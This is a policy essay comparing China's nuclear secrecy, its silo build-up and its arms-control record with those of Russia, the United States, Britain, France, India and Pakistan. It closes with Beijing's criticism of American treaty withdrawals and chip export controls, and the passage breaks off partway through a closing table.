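Russia has never published the total size of its nuclear stockpile. Under New START, it gave the United States a count of its deployed long-range warheads and launchers twice a year, and the State Department published the overall figures. The last count, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. It left out warheads in storage and all shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates, without much confidence, that Russia has 1,794 shorter-range weapons. The published count therefore covered about a third of the Russian stockpile.

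The two countries also gave each other a great deal of unpublished information. Before Russia suspended the treaty, they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications about their forces. Russia has released no count of its forces since, and the United States stopped publishing its own after May 2023, when it declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. The treaty's expiry in February 2026 ended the obligation to exchange data.

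Outside researchers had used the totals to work out how many warheads each type of Russian missile carried, and they expect their estimates to be less accurate without them. This matters because Russia could, in theory, take enough warheads out of storage to expand its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but its submarines would take months and its land-based missiles several years.

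Moscow opened its forces to American inspectors because it got the same access to American forces in return. Nobody has tested whether China would accept such an arrangement, because China has never joined a treaty that included one.

### How outsiders found the silos

In the summer of 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, then both at the Middlebury Institute, found about 120 construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen found a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, and Roderick Lee, a researcher at a US Air Force institute, identified a third near Yulin. They all used commercial satellite images. The sites stood out because the builders had covered the holes with domes like those analysts had already seen at a Chinese missile training area.

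Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, each about three kilometres from the next. China is also adding about 30 silos for its older, liquid-fuelled DF-5 missiles. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based long-range missiles and equal about three quarters of the American force.

Satellite images can show how many silos China has built, but they can't easily show what is inside. In its latest report on China's military, from December 2025, the Pentagon put the warhead stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024, with production slower than in earlier years, but still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also judged that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not confirm the loading from commercial images, but he notes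 that the Pentagon may have learned of it from spies or intercepted communications.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 620 warheads in the text of their July 2026 survey (its online summary gives 600). Their total is similar to the Pentagon's, but it exceeds 600 only because they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos, where they have seen no widespread loading. Without those warheads, the total would be roughly 460. As a compromise, the table of Chinese forces in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 320 launchers for the DF-31B missile but only 150 warheads for them.

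The two estimates are close partly because the researchers adjusted theirs to fit the Pentagon's. The main disagreement is about evidence, because the Pentagon says China has filled many of the silos and outsiders can't check that claim.

### What Beijing has said about them

China did not announce the silos. After the discovery, state media dismissed them as windmills, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025). When the Pentagon described the fields in its 2023 report, China's defence ministry accused it of sensationalising "the nonexistent" but did not say outright that there were no silos. The institute treats that response as a denial. Kristensen and colleagues write that Beijing has not denied the fields and has "barely acknowledged" them, which seems more accurate.

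China came closest to acknowledging the silos at a military parade in September 2025. One vehicle carried a missile canister marked DF-31BJ, and Korda thinks the J stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the military uses for silos.

Two months later the government published a white paper on arms control, which said that China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and will never join an arms race. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments... for itself* (2026) points out that the paper's only explanation of the build-up was that it safeguards China's security and global stability. China has never said how large the minimum is, and the minimum can double without a new definition, so the phrase gives other governments little information. Beijing described its arsenal in much the same terms when it had fewer than 300 warheads. *Opportunities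 and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports that Chinese participants at unofficial talks in July 2025 said the present arsenal was still too small for minimum deterrence.

### Whether a weaker state needs secrecy

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that transparency favors strong states. A state with few weapons has to worry that an enemy could destroy them all in a first strike. The enemy would need to know where the weapons were, and it would need to know the total to be sure it had found them all. Otherwise it would risk losing a city to a missile it missed, and that risk may be enough to deter it. A state with thousands of warheads gives up much less by publishing a total.

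The argument that secrecy protected China's weapons was a good one for most of the country's nuclear history. The Chinese experts Li Bin and Wu Riqiang advised the government to protect its weapons by hiding some of them, which they thought mattered more than how many it had. American missiles were also getting more accurate. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had an 8 percent chance of destroying a Chinese silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance in 2017.

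Their estimate can show how much a larger force improves the odds that some silos survive. Suppose the United States fires two such warheads at every silo and each has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying it. Each silo then has a 4 percent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2). Of the 18 silos China used to have for its DF-5s, fewer than one would survive on average, and the chance of losing all 18 would be about 48 percent (0.96^18). With 100 loaded silos, four would survive on average, and the chance of losing all of them would be under 2 percent. With 320, about 13 would survive on average.

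China also has mobile missiles, which can hide in tunnels across large mountain areas. Kristensen and colleagues think no enemy could stop China from retaliating with some of them. So the case for secrecy has weakened as the force has grown, but it hasn't disappeared. The calculation ignores failures that could affect many silos at once. In early 2024 American intelligence reportedly found that some silo lids did not open properly because of corruption, and more than 30 silos at Yumen were under covers that spring, probably for repairs. The United States also has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles and plans a much larger defence, called Golden Dome, so Chinese commanders might not consider thirteen surviving missiles enough.

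China still has a good military reason not to disclose which silos hold missiles. If it has loaded 100 of the 320, an attacker who knew which silos were loaded could target them with 200 warheads, at two per silo. Without that knowledge, the attacker would need 640 to target every silo, about two thirds of the number that the United States deploys on its submarines.

The need to hide its missiles is a poor reason for China not to publish its warhead total. The United States has announced its total without revealing where its submarines are, and an attacker who learned that China had 620 warheads would be no closer to finding its mobile missiles. In 1979 the Carter administration proposed a system based on this distinction. It would have moved 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, with openings in the roofs so that Soviet satellites could periodically check the number of missiles without learning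 which shelters normally held them. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. China could do something similar with its silo fields.

Publishing the total may be dangerous for a country with a very small arsenal, because an attacker would know when it had found every weapon. That worry made sense when China had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States. It is a weak reason for secrecy now that China has more than 600 warheads and foreigners publish fairly close estimates every year.

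The argument also does nothing to justify secrecy about intentions. A statement of why China is expanding, or roughly how large a force it wants by 2035, would not help anyone target its forces. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, wrote that policymakers and scholars outside China did not know why Beijing was building up so fast. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, has since argued from Chinese-language sources that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, and worried mainly about whether its weapons would survive. This may well be right, but Beijing could have said it years ago. Chinese officials say that declared intentions matter more than numbers, which makes their silence on this point harder to defend.

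Zhang's account does suggest one honest reason for China not to name a final size for its arsenal. He expects the size to depend heavily on which missile defences Washington builds, and China can't know that yet. Beijing could reasonably refuse to promise a ceiling while American missile defences have no limit. It could still explain what worries it. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposes that the two governments share threat assessments so they can talk without discussing stockpile numbers.

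China has also become more secretive about its plutonium. It used to report its civilian stock to the International Atomic Energy Agency under voluntary guidelines, but has not done so since 2017. It is building two reactors that by some estimates could produce 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for dozens of warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use only, and some experts consider them an inefficient way to make weapons material. If the programme is civilian, reporting the plutonium would not expose any weapons to attack, so fear of a first strike cannot explain why China stopped reporting it.

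### Why hide something that satellites can see

The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds China's handling of the silos irrational. Silos are hard to hide, and a country that builds them to deter an enemy should want the enemy to know. It quotes Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, who argues that if American capabilities were the main reason for the build-up, Beijing "had every reason to say so directly". The institute's explanation is that Xi wants a larger arsenal as a sign of national power, and that a closed circle around him no longer consults the experts who might have noticed the contradiction.

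That may be part of the explanation, since other scholars also report that the experts have lost influence. But a simpler explanation is that silence was a rational choice. Foreign researchers publicized the silos, so China got the deterrent effect without an announcement. By saying nothing, it preserved doubt about which silos were full and avoided explaining how 320 new silos fit a minimum deterrent. An official statement might also have brought more pressure to join arms control talks. China lost some trust abroad by staying silent, but its leaders may have considered that an acceptable tradeoff.

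### How secrecy makes rivals plan for the worst

The usual reply to China is that when a government hides its forces, its rivals assume the worst. If the silos were all empty, they would add nothing to China's forces. If each held a missile with one warhead, they would add 320 warheads, and if each missile carried three, they would add 960. American planners who can't rule out the last case will be tempted to prepare for it.

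Some Americans do reason this way. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Senator Tom Cotton, who said that because the Pentagon had underestimated China before, it was "fair to assume that China will move even faster". It also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate.

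The general's claim is wrong over any longer period. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. In 2022 the Pentagon projected 1,500 by 2035, but it has not repeated that figure. American forecasts have missed in both directions, which is unsurprising when China publishes nothing to correct them.

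Soviet secrecy had a similar effect in the late 1950s. American officials could see little of the Soviet Union, Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and many Americans came to believe in a large "missile gap". By the end of 1961 satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

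Washington built far more than it needed to match the Soviet force even after it had better information, which is a reason not to expect too much from Chinese disclosure. The silos themselves would probably have provoked much of the American reaction, whatever Beijing said. In 2023 a congressional commission recommended preparing to deploy more American warheads, and an official Chinese total of 500 would hardly have changed its mind. Washington would also have had no way to verify the total. An unverified number is still useful, because a government that publishes one can be caught in a lie, but it would lower worst-case estimates only among people who already half believed it.

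Secrecy can also help China by hiding weakness. Until foreigners learned of the faulty silo lids, they had to treat every silo as working. Even so, secrecy now seems to hurt Beijing more than it helps. Beijing fears American missile defences and accurate American missiles, and its silence makes it easier for Americans who want more of both to argue for them.

### Reluctance to accept inspection

China's secrecy is much better evidence about whether it would accept inspections than about whether it would cheat. States that later kept their promises and states that broke them have both hidden their arsenals. The United States concealed its stockpile totals for decades, which broke no treaty, and the Soviet Union concealed both the weapons that treaties allowed and the biological weapons they banned. When no agreement restricts a weapon, an honest government has nearly as much reason to hide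 it as a dishonest one, so secrecy about it should barely change anyone's estimate of a government's honesty.

China's recent conduct suggests that any negotiation over nuclear inspections would be long and difficult. It suspended arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024, and before the two presidents met in May 2026 it said that it would not discuss the size of its arsenal. The Pentagon reports that China has "no appetite" for a two-way agreement to give notice of missile launches, even though such an agreement would reveal very little. But China warned the United States and some other governments before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

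China's reluctance to accept inspections seems to depend on what the inspectors would see and what China would get in return. China accepts routine international inspections of its declared chemical plants because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them of every member with such plants. This fits Gallagher's view that Beijing is more willing to be transparent within a binding treaty. But chemical plants are far easier to open to inspectors than missile silos, and a negotiator should expect China to ask for fewer visits, longer notice and more off-limits areas than Russia accepted under New START.

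China's partners would have good reason to insist on strong inspections, because weak ones would make cheating easier to hide. But if China refused strong inspections, that would not prove it was cheating. Withholding information that it had agreed to give would be stronger evidence, and the closest known case is its failure to declare its suspected past biological weapons programme.

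## Britain and France as the comparison for a mid-sized nuclear power

Britain and France seem at first to be a fairer comparison for China than the United States and Russia, which have thousands of warheads. Like China, each built an arsenal of hundreds of warheads, enough to do terrible damage to a stronger enemy without matching its numbers. None of the three took part in the American-Russian reductions or has ever had a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear forces to comply with, leave or break, so any restraint they have shown was voluntary.

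### Testing

Until 1996 France and China behaved much alike. In May 1995 the members of the NPT called on the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" until a test ban took effect. China tested within days. A month later the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced an end to the testing moratorium France had kept since 1992, and France set off six more devices in the South Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. Both governments wanted more data before a ban. China's last acknowledged test followed in July, and both countries signed the test ban treaty in September.

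After that, the French and Chinese records differ. France ratified the test ban treaty in 1998, as Britain did, and dismantled its Pacific test site. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, describes the dismantling as irreversible. China has not ratified the treaty and still works at its Lop Nur test site. Dismantling a site is better evidence of intent than ratifying a treaty that is not in force, because France would now need years to prepare a test. But France also had more reason to close its site, which was on Polynesian atolls far from Paris. The last tests there had set off riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine. China's site is in its own desert, where the government can ignore anyone who objects.

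Britain gave up the least by accepting a test ban. It has not tested since 1991, according to the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), but it had been using the American site in Nevada for three decades. When Congress halted American testing in 1992, Britain had nowhere to test, though ministers had wanted to continue. Britain also exchanges nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement. China had no such partner, and it had carried out only about as many tests as Britain and less than a quarter of France's 210. China would therefore give up more by ratifying than Britain or France did, which makes its failure to ratify easier to understand but doesn't explain why it signed, promised to ratify and then put off ratifying for 30 years.

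### Reductions and weapons material

The British stockpile peaked at about 500 warheads in the 1970s, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and is now less than half that. France has also halved its arsenal. Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury told the NPT conference in New York that France had eliminated its land-based missiles and cut its submarine and air forces by a third (*Statement by Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury*, 2026).

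China has never announced a reduction, but it had far fewer warheads to cut. Around 2019, after the British and French cuts, France and China each had roughly 300 warheads and Britain about 200. It would have been unreasonable to ask China to halve an arsenal that size just because France had halved a larger one.

The European cuts were also easy to reverse. In 2010 Britain promised to lower its ceiling from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s, carry no more than 40 warheads on each submarine, down from 48, and keep no more than 120 available for use (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *UK's Nuclear Inventory*, 2025). The government reaffirmed these pledges in 2015. In March 2021 it announced in its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* that the reduction was "no longer possible" and raised the ceiling to 260.

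Russia's ambassador in Washington called Britain's new ceiling of 260 warheads a 40 percent increase, measuring from the abandoned target of 180. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2021), called it an increase of about 15 percent, measuring from the old ceiling of 225. Neither percentage measures a change in the actual stockpile. The ministry stressed that 260 was a ceiling and not a target, and the usual outside estimate for January 2026 is still 225 warheads, so Britain may not have added any. The episode still matters for forecasting because Britain could drop its pledge without leaving a treaty or giving notice.

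Britain and France differ from China more sharply on weapons material. Britain has observed a moratorium on producing it since 1995, though it reserves the right to resume, and declared its total stocks in 1998. France has dismantled its production plants. China has never declared a moratorium, although most experts think it stopped making plutonium for weapons around 1990. In May, Lazar-Sury urged "the States concerned" to declare one, clearly referring to China without naming it.

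The same moratorium would constrain China much more than Britain or France. Independent experts estimate that Britain and China each have about three tonnes of plutonium for weapons and that France has about six. At four kilograms per warhead, three tonnes is enough for roughly 750 warheads, which is more than three times the British stockpile but only about a fifth more than the Chinese one. Britain can therefore stop production and still build every warhead it could plausibly want, whereas a Chinese government that wants 1,000 warheads probably cannot. China's refusal is some evidence of how far it means to expand, but weaker evidence that Britain and France are more restrained by temperament.

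### What they publish and what they now withhold

In 2010 Britain began publishing a ceiling on its total warhead stockpile. In 2021 it stopped publishing how many warheads were available for use and how many warheads and missiles its submarines carried, arguing that ambiguity "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors". Chinese officials could use the same argument to defend their own secrecy. Four years later, in its draft report to the NPT's members, Britain complained about "a lack of transparency" from some other nuclear powers. The complaint was somewhat inconsistent with Britain's own secrecy, but Britain still publishes a ceiling on its stockpile, which China has never done.

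France went further in 2026. Since 2008 it had said that it had fewer than 300 warheads, and in 2015 President Hollande also gave the number of missiles. On 2 March 2026, President Macron said that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). He added, "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal" (translated in Flatoff, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). The French text gives no target, ceiling or timetable. Its only stated reason for the secrecy is to cut short speculation, though secrecy will presumably encourage it. The increase is France's first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026).

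The French defence ministry maintains that France still offers "adequate" transparency because it will continue to describe its doctrine, forces and modernisation programmes. That is more than China offers. But France, like China, now withholds its total number of warheads, and it is doing so while expanding its arsenal. The old figure will remain a useful guide for a few years, but it will become less reliable as France adds an undisclosed number of warheads.

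Britain and France describe their arsenals in terms as flexible as China's. Britain keeps the "minimum amount of destructive power" that deterrence requires, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026), a guide for members of parliament. France says it keeps its arsenal at the lowest level that the strategic situation allows, and its defence ministry says the increase in the arsenal does not change this.

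### Their conditions for joining nuclear talks

Moscow has tried for half a century to have British and French weapons counted in its negotiations with Washington. PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, traces the demand from the first strategic arms talks to the aftermath of New START, and finds that London and Paris consistently resisted it to protect the independence of their forces. Russia makes the demand partly because the American, British and French stockpiles together come to about 4,200 warheads, close to its own 4,400. Washington has a similar interest in counting China's warheads. When Russia and the United States met in Geneva in 2021, Russia wanted Britain and France in future talks and the United States wanted China (Cyprus Mail, *Russia wants UK and France in nuclear talks, the US wants China*, 2021). In 2026 the Kremlin still insisted that talks could not move forward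 without the European nuclear states, according to TASS.

China's answer to Washington resembles the one Britain and France have long given Moscow. In 1982 China told the United Nations it would join in disarmament once the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and building nuclear weapons and halved their arsenals. The following year President Mitterrand set conditions for France, including a much smaller gap between its forces and the superpowers' and limits on missile defences. Britain said it would review its position if the superpowers made very large cuts. Washington and Moscow have since cut their stockpiles by more than 80 percent, and none of the three has joined them.

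Britain, France and China can each reply that the gap with the United States is still wide. The American stockpile is about 16 times as large as Britain's, 13 times as large as France's and six times as large as China's. This excuse is weakening fastest for China, which has closed much of the gap by building up its arsenal. Lazar-Sury drew a distinction that suits France, saying that France and Britain were in a "radically different situation" from nuclear powers with "disproportionate arsenals", a phrase that seems to group China with the United States and Russia.

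Britain, France and China responded differently to an American proposal in 2026 for multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. France supported the talks on condition that they take place "on an equitable basis". Britain expressed its support in a statement to the UN General Assembly, *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said in April that China "has no interest" in the talks, which he saw as an American attempt to shift the burden of disarmament onto others.

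This counts only slightly against China. Britain and France are American allies, the proposal was aimed mainly at China, and nobody was asking Britain or France to accept a limit. All five recognised nuclear powers already meet in the P5 process, a forum that Britain founded in 2009 and France has chaired since the summer. Britain says the forum is not a place to negotiate binding measures. China has been reluctant to agree to new steps there, though less so than Russia, according to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. The French Delegation reported that all five promised in May to begin a more substantial dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

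In his March speech Macron called France's own arms control record exemplary and complained that China "ne s'associe à rien" (joins nothing). France has done far more than China on the test ban and weapons material. But neither country has ever accepted a negotiated limit on its warheads, and China does belong to the NPT and to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons.

### The three records side by side

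The warhead figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 225 | 290 | 620 |
| Largest stockpile so far | About 500, in the 1970s | About 540, in the early 1990s | The present one |
| Last acknowledged test | 1991 | January 1996 | July 1996 |
| Test ban | Ratified 1998 | Ratified 1998 | Signed only |
| Test site | Used the American one in Nevada | Dismantled its Pacific site | Still active at Lop Nur |
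| Production of weapons material | Moratorium since 1995 | Dismantled its plants | No declared moratorium |
| Stockpile total | Publishes a ceiling of 260 | Published a ceiling until 2026 | Has never published one |
| Recent direction | Raised its ceiling in 2021 | Ordered an increase in 2026 | More than doubled since 2019 |
| Treaty limit on warheads | None | None | None |
| American proposal for talks, 2026 | Supports it | Supports it, with a condition | Rejects it |

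### Where the match breaks down

The United States has promised to defend Britain and France through NATO, and its nuclear arsenal is more than ten times the size of either of theirs. Britain's submarines also carry American-made missiles, and the F-35A jets it is buying for NATO's nuclear mission would carry American bombs under American control. France does not take part in that mission, but the alliance still covers it. A government in this position can halve its arsenal without much risk. China has no such ally, and its most likely nuclear opponent is the United States.

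If American protection explains European restraint, that restraint should weaken when the protection looks less certain, and this seems to be happening. Macron cited the reordering of American priorities as one reason for Europeans to take charge of their own security, and by June ten European countries were discussing cooperation with French nuclear forces. Russia's war in Ukraine also contributed to the French increase, so it is unclear how much of it is due to doubts about Washington.

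Missile defence is another difference between them and China, though a less clear one. American interceptors are not meant to stop British or French missiles. But interceptors have protected Moscow since the 1970s, and Britain spent about £1 billion on a secret programme, Chevaline, to get its warheads past them, even though the ABM Treaty limited the Soviet system to 100 interceptors. When Macron explained why France needed more warheads, he began with improvements in rivals' defences, and he mentioned the American Golden Dome plan as an example of the same trend. Chinese scholars give much the same reason for China's build-up. The French decision makes their explanation more believable, because France has good reason not to help Beijing's case.

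Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find it. China's submarines are now on patrol almost constantly too, but most of its warheads are meant for land-based missiles, so it has a better reason than Britain or France to want more warheads.

None of these differences explains how fast China's arsenal has grown. SIPRI's estimate rose from 350 warheads in January 2021 to 620 in January 2026, or about 54 a year. If Britain built up to its new ceiling, it would add 35 warheads, which China adds in about eight months. France has not said how many warheads it will build, but it rules out trying to match larger powers and has shown no sign of doubling its arsenal.

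### Whether India or Pakistan is a closer match

India and Pakistan face threats more like those China faces. Neither has a nuclear ally. India has to deter both Pakistan and China, which has more than three times as many warheads as India. Pakistan faces a much larger neighbour that is developing missile defences. Both have continued to enlarge their arsenals. India also seems to have begun deploying warheads in peacetime, with twelve on missiles in January 2026 and none a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's report of SIPRI's findings.

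China's treaty record looks good next to those of India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT or signed the test ban and both tested in 1998. Neither country publishes a warhead total, and for most of the time since 2009 Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of weapons material. This suggests that secrecy and a reluctance to accept limits are common among nuclear states that face a stronger rival alone. If so, China's reticence would reflect its situation more than its government.

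The comparison with India and Pakistan is less favourable to China on arsenal growth. SIPRI's estimate for India rose from 156 warheads in 2021 to 180 in 2025, about six a year, although India is weaker relative to China than it would like and has no American security guarantee. The estimate for Pakistan rose by five over the same period. Having dangerous neighbours evidently does not force a state to double its arsenal. But India and Pakistan are much poorer than China and might have built faster if they could have afforded it.

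India and Pakistan have two practices that would be welcome from China. Every January since 1992, even through several armed clashes, they have exchanged lists of the nuclear facilities they have agreed not to attack. Since 2005 they have also had an agreement to warn each other of ballistic missile tests. China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but does not want one with the United States. Because India and Pakistan have kept up these practices despite their bitter rivalry, mistrust is a weaker excuse for China's position.

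India and Pakistan are a better comparison than Britain and France for studying how a threatened state behaves, but a worse one for judging how well China meets its obligations. As a recognised nuclear power under the NPT, China has accepted a duty to negotiate towards disarmament, and it has signed the test ban. Britain and France have the same duties, unlike India and Pakistan.

### How the gap has moved since 2021

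China's record on the test ban looked worse than Britain's and France's in 2021 and still does. If the American accusation about June 2020 is true, the difference is far larger than a missing ratification. China also remains behind them on weapons material, and its new reactors have given others more reason to ask for a moratorium.

The gap in openness between China and the two European powers has narrowed, mostly because Britain and France now disclose less. Before March 2021, both published a ceiling on their warheads, and Britain also gave the number available for use. Now Britain publishes only its ceiling, and France no longer publishes one. Western officials can still say that China discloses the least, but they can no longer present regular publication of warhead numbers as normal for a responsible mid-sized nuclear power.

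The gap in arsenal size between China and the two European powers has widened so much that the comparison is failing. In early 2021 China's arsenal was somewhat larger than France's. If China has 1,000 warheads by 2030, as the Pentagon expects, its arsenal will be roughly midway, by ratio, between France's and the current American one. Beijing will then find it hard to claim the exemptions of a small nuclear power.

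China compares well with Britain and France on one point, its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Britain is deliberately vague about when it would use them, and France reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning shot. Nobody can verify China's promise, and China has begun to keep missiles ready in silos, which may mean it now interprets the promise more loosely. But it has repeated the promise since 1964, whereas Britain abandoned its pledge to cut to 180 warheads after eleven years.

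## How Beijing uses the American record

When American officials criticise China's arms control record, Chinese officials usually respond by citing America's. They point mainly to the treaties the United States has left, and increasingly to its restrictions on exporting advanced technology. Much of what they say about the treaty withdrawals is accurate, but it explains less about China's own conduct than they suggest.

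### From a tweet to a white paper

On 22 June 2020 American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna to discuss extending New START. (Washington now alleges that China secretly tested a nuclear device that day.) The Trump administration had invited China, which declined, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller. The American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, tweeted a photograph of an empty seat beside Chinese flags and accused Beijing of hiding a "crash nuclear build-up".

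Fu Cong, who ran the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, replied with a list of "glaring omissions" from the State Department's compliance report. He began with the American exits from the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies. He added that the United States had withdrawn its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty and blocked a verification protocol for the BWC. He also said it still held chemical weapons, was considering nuclear tests and was delaying the extension of New START.

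*Fact, Fiction in China's Critique of U.S. Arms Control*, from the American government's international broadcaster VOA, checked Fu's list item by item. It called the item on treaty withdrawals misleading, because Fu left out the American reasons and because the compliance report did discuss the INF withdrawal. It also rejected his claim that the United States was the only possessor of chemical weapons that had not finished destroying them. That rejection was too harsh, because no other country was still destroying a stockpile it had declared as its own. VOA's counterexamples were countries suspected of hiding stocks and the shells that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Fu's bigger mistake was to expect a compliance report to cover lawful withdrawals.

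Chinese officials objected to each American exit as it happened. When the United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that Washington wanted to "unilaterally seek military and strategic edge", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. That objection was probably sincere, because the treaty restricted American and Russian missiles but not China's. In May 2020 another spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said that leaving Open Skies would harm "mutual military trust and transparency", as Xinhua's *China regrets US withdrawal from Open Skies treaty* (2020) reported. This objection looks more rhetorical, since China had never applied to join Open Skies and publishes no warhead count.

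In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It accuses "a certain country" of leaving the ABM and INF treaties and building missile defences that damaged global stability. The passage doesn't name the United States, but a footnote gives the treaties' full titles, which include the country's name. The paper omits Russia's banned missile, its suspension of New START and its revoked ratification of the test ban. An annex lists the test ban among the treaties that China "has joined", although China has signed but not ratified it.

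Chinese diplomats repeated the charge at the NPT conference in New York in spring 2026. Sun Xiaobo, who now holds Fu's old post, said that one country "arbitrarily withdraws" from arms control agreements (Sun, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, 2026). Two days later, his delegation asked the conference to express concern about the lapse of the INF Treaty and of the ABM Treaty, which had ended 24 years earlier (China's Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I*, 2026). The conference reached no agreement, mainly because the United States and Iran could not settle how a final document should refer to Iran.

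Sun went further at the UN General Assembly in October. He named the United States, listed its double standards and withdrawals, and called them "the fundamental cause" of the stalemate in multilateral arms control, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

### Export controls as a second grievance

The white paper also accuses countries with a "small yard with high fences" mentality of restricting developing countries' technology "in the name of nonproliferation". It does not mention chips, but the phrase comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who used it to describe American controls on advanced technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. China complained to the World Trade Organization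 that December.

China had already taken the wider argument to the UN in October 2021, when it introduced a resolution on "peaceful uses" of science and technology. The resolution asserts every state's "inalienable right" to the fullest possible exchange of technology, equipment and materials for peaceful purposes. The General Assembly adopted it that year, although the United States and most of its allies voted against it, and has adopted it twice since. In October 2026 Sun said China would submit it again, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

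The wording closely follows the NPT, which gives its members an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy. But states without nuclear weapons get that right in exchange for renouncing the weapons and accepting inspections. A company or government that buys advanced chips makes no comparable promise, and an inspector would have more trouble telling how the chips were being used.

The same demand appears in China's proposals for governing AI. In the white paper, the government calls for a UN-centred framework for military AI and for human control over weapons, but it also opposes "overextending the concept of national security" and wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". In his October speech, Sun called for human control and responsible use, but also for balancing security rules against technological development. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China had also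 objected to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

Beijing's complaint is fair, because the United States did not impose the chip controls in response to any treaty violation. But China also restricts exports for strategic reasons. In 2025, at the height of a tariff dispute with Washington, it required licences to export several rare earth metals and magnets that foreign manufacturers depend on. China's resolution cannot have been a response to the chip controls, because it was introduced a year before them. Earlier American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei may have contributed to it.

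### Hypocrisy, cause and excuse

Chinese officials tend to conflate three claims. They suggest that the United States is hypocritical, that its conduct caused China's position on arms control, and that its conduct excuses that position. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

To show hypocrisy, Beijing needs cases in which Washington demands something it does not do itself. American treaty withdrawals are weak evidence of this because Washington does not accuse China of leaving treaties. Beijing could make a better case by citing Washington's refusals to publish its own warhead total, and its claim to be in full compliance while its chemical weapons were overdue for destruction. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore partly right, but it concerns Washington's conduct and could be completely right without explaining anything China has done.

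The causal claim requires evidence that China would have acted differently if the United States had kept its treaties. Records of Chinese decisions would be the best evidence, but outsiders see few of them. A simpler test is the order of events, since an American treaty exit cannot have caused a Chinese refusal that came before it. Another test is whether China's position softened at any time when American conduct improved.

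To use the American record as an excuse, Beijing has to show that American conduct released it from an obligation. Treaty law allows a state to suspend some obligations when another party seriously breaches them, but a lawful withdrawal is not a breach, and China did not belong to the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties. China has a stronger grievance over the Iran deal because it took part, but that deal put no limits on Chinese weapons. China's duty under the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament does not depend on whether the United States stays in other treaties.

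American conduct gives China a better excuse for declining steps it has no obligation to take than for breaking commitments it has made. No treaty requires China to accept a particular American proposal, and it can reasonably question the value of a deal that the next American president can leave.

### What China said while the treaties were intact

| Date | American commitments at the time | China's position |
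|---|---|---|
| 1982 | ABM Treaty in force; no exits yet | Will join nuclear cuts after the superpowers halve their arsenals and stop testing and building |
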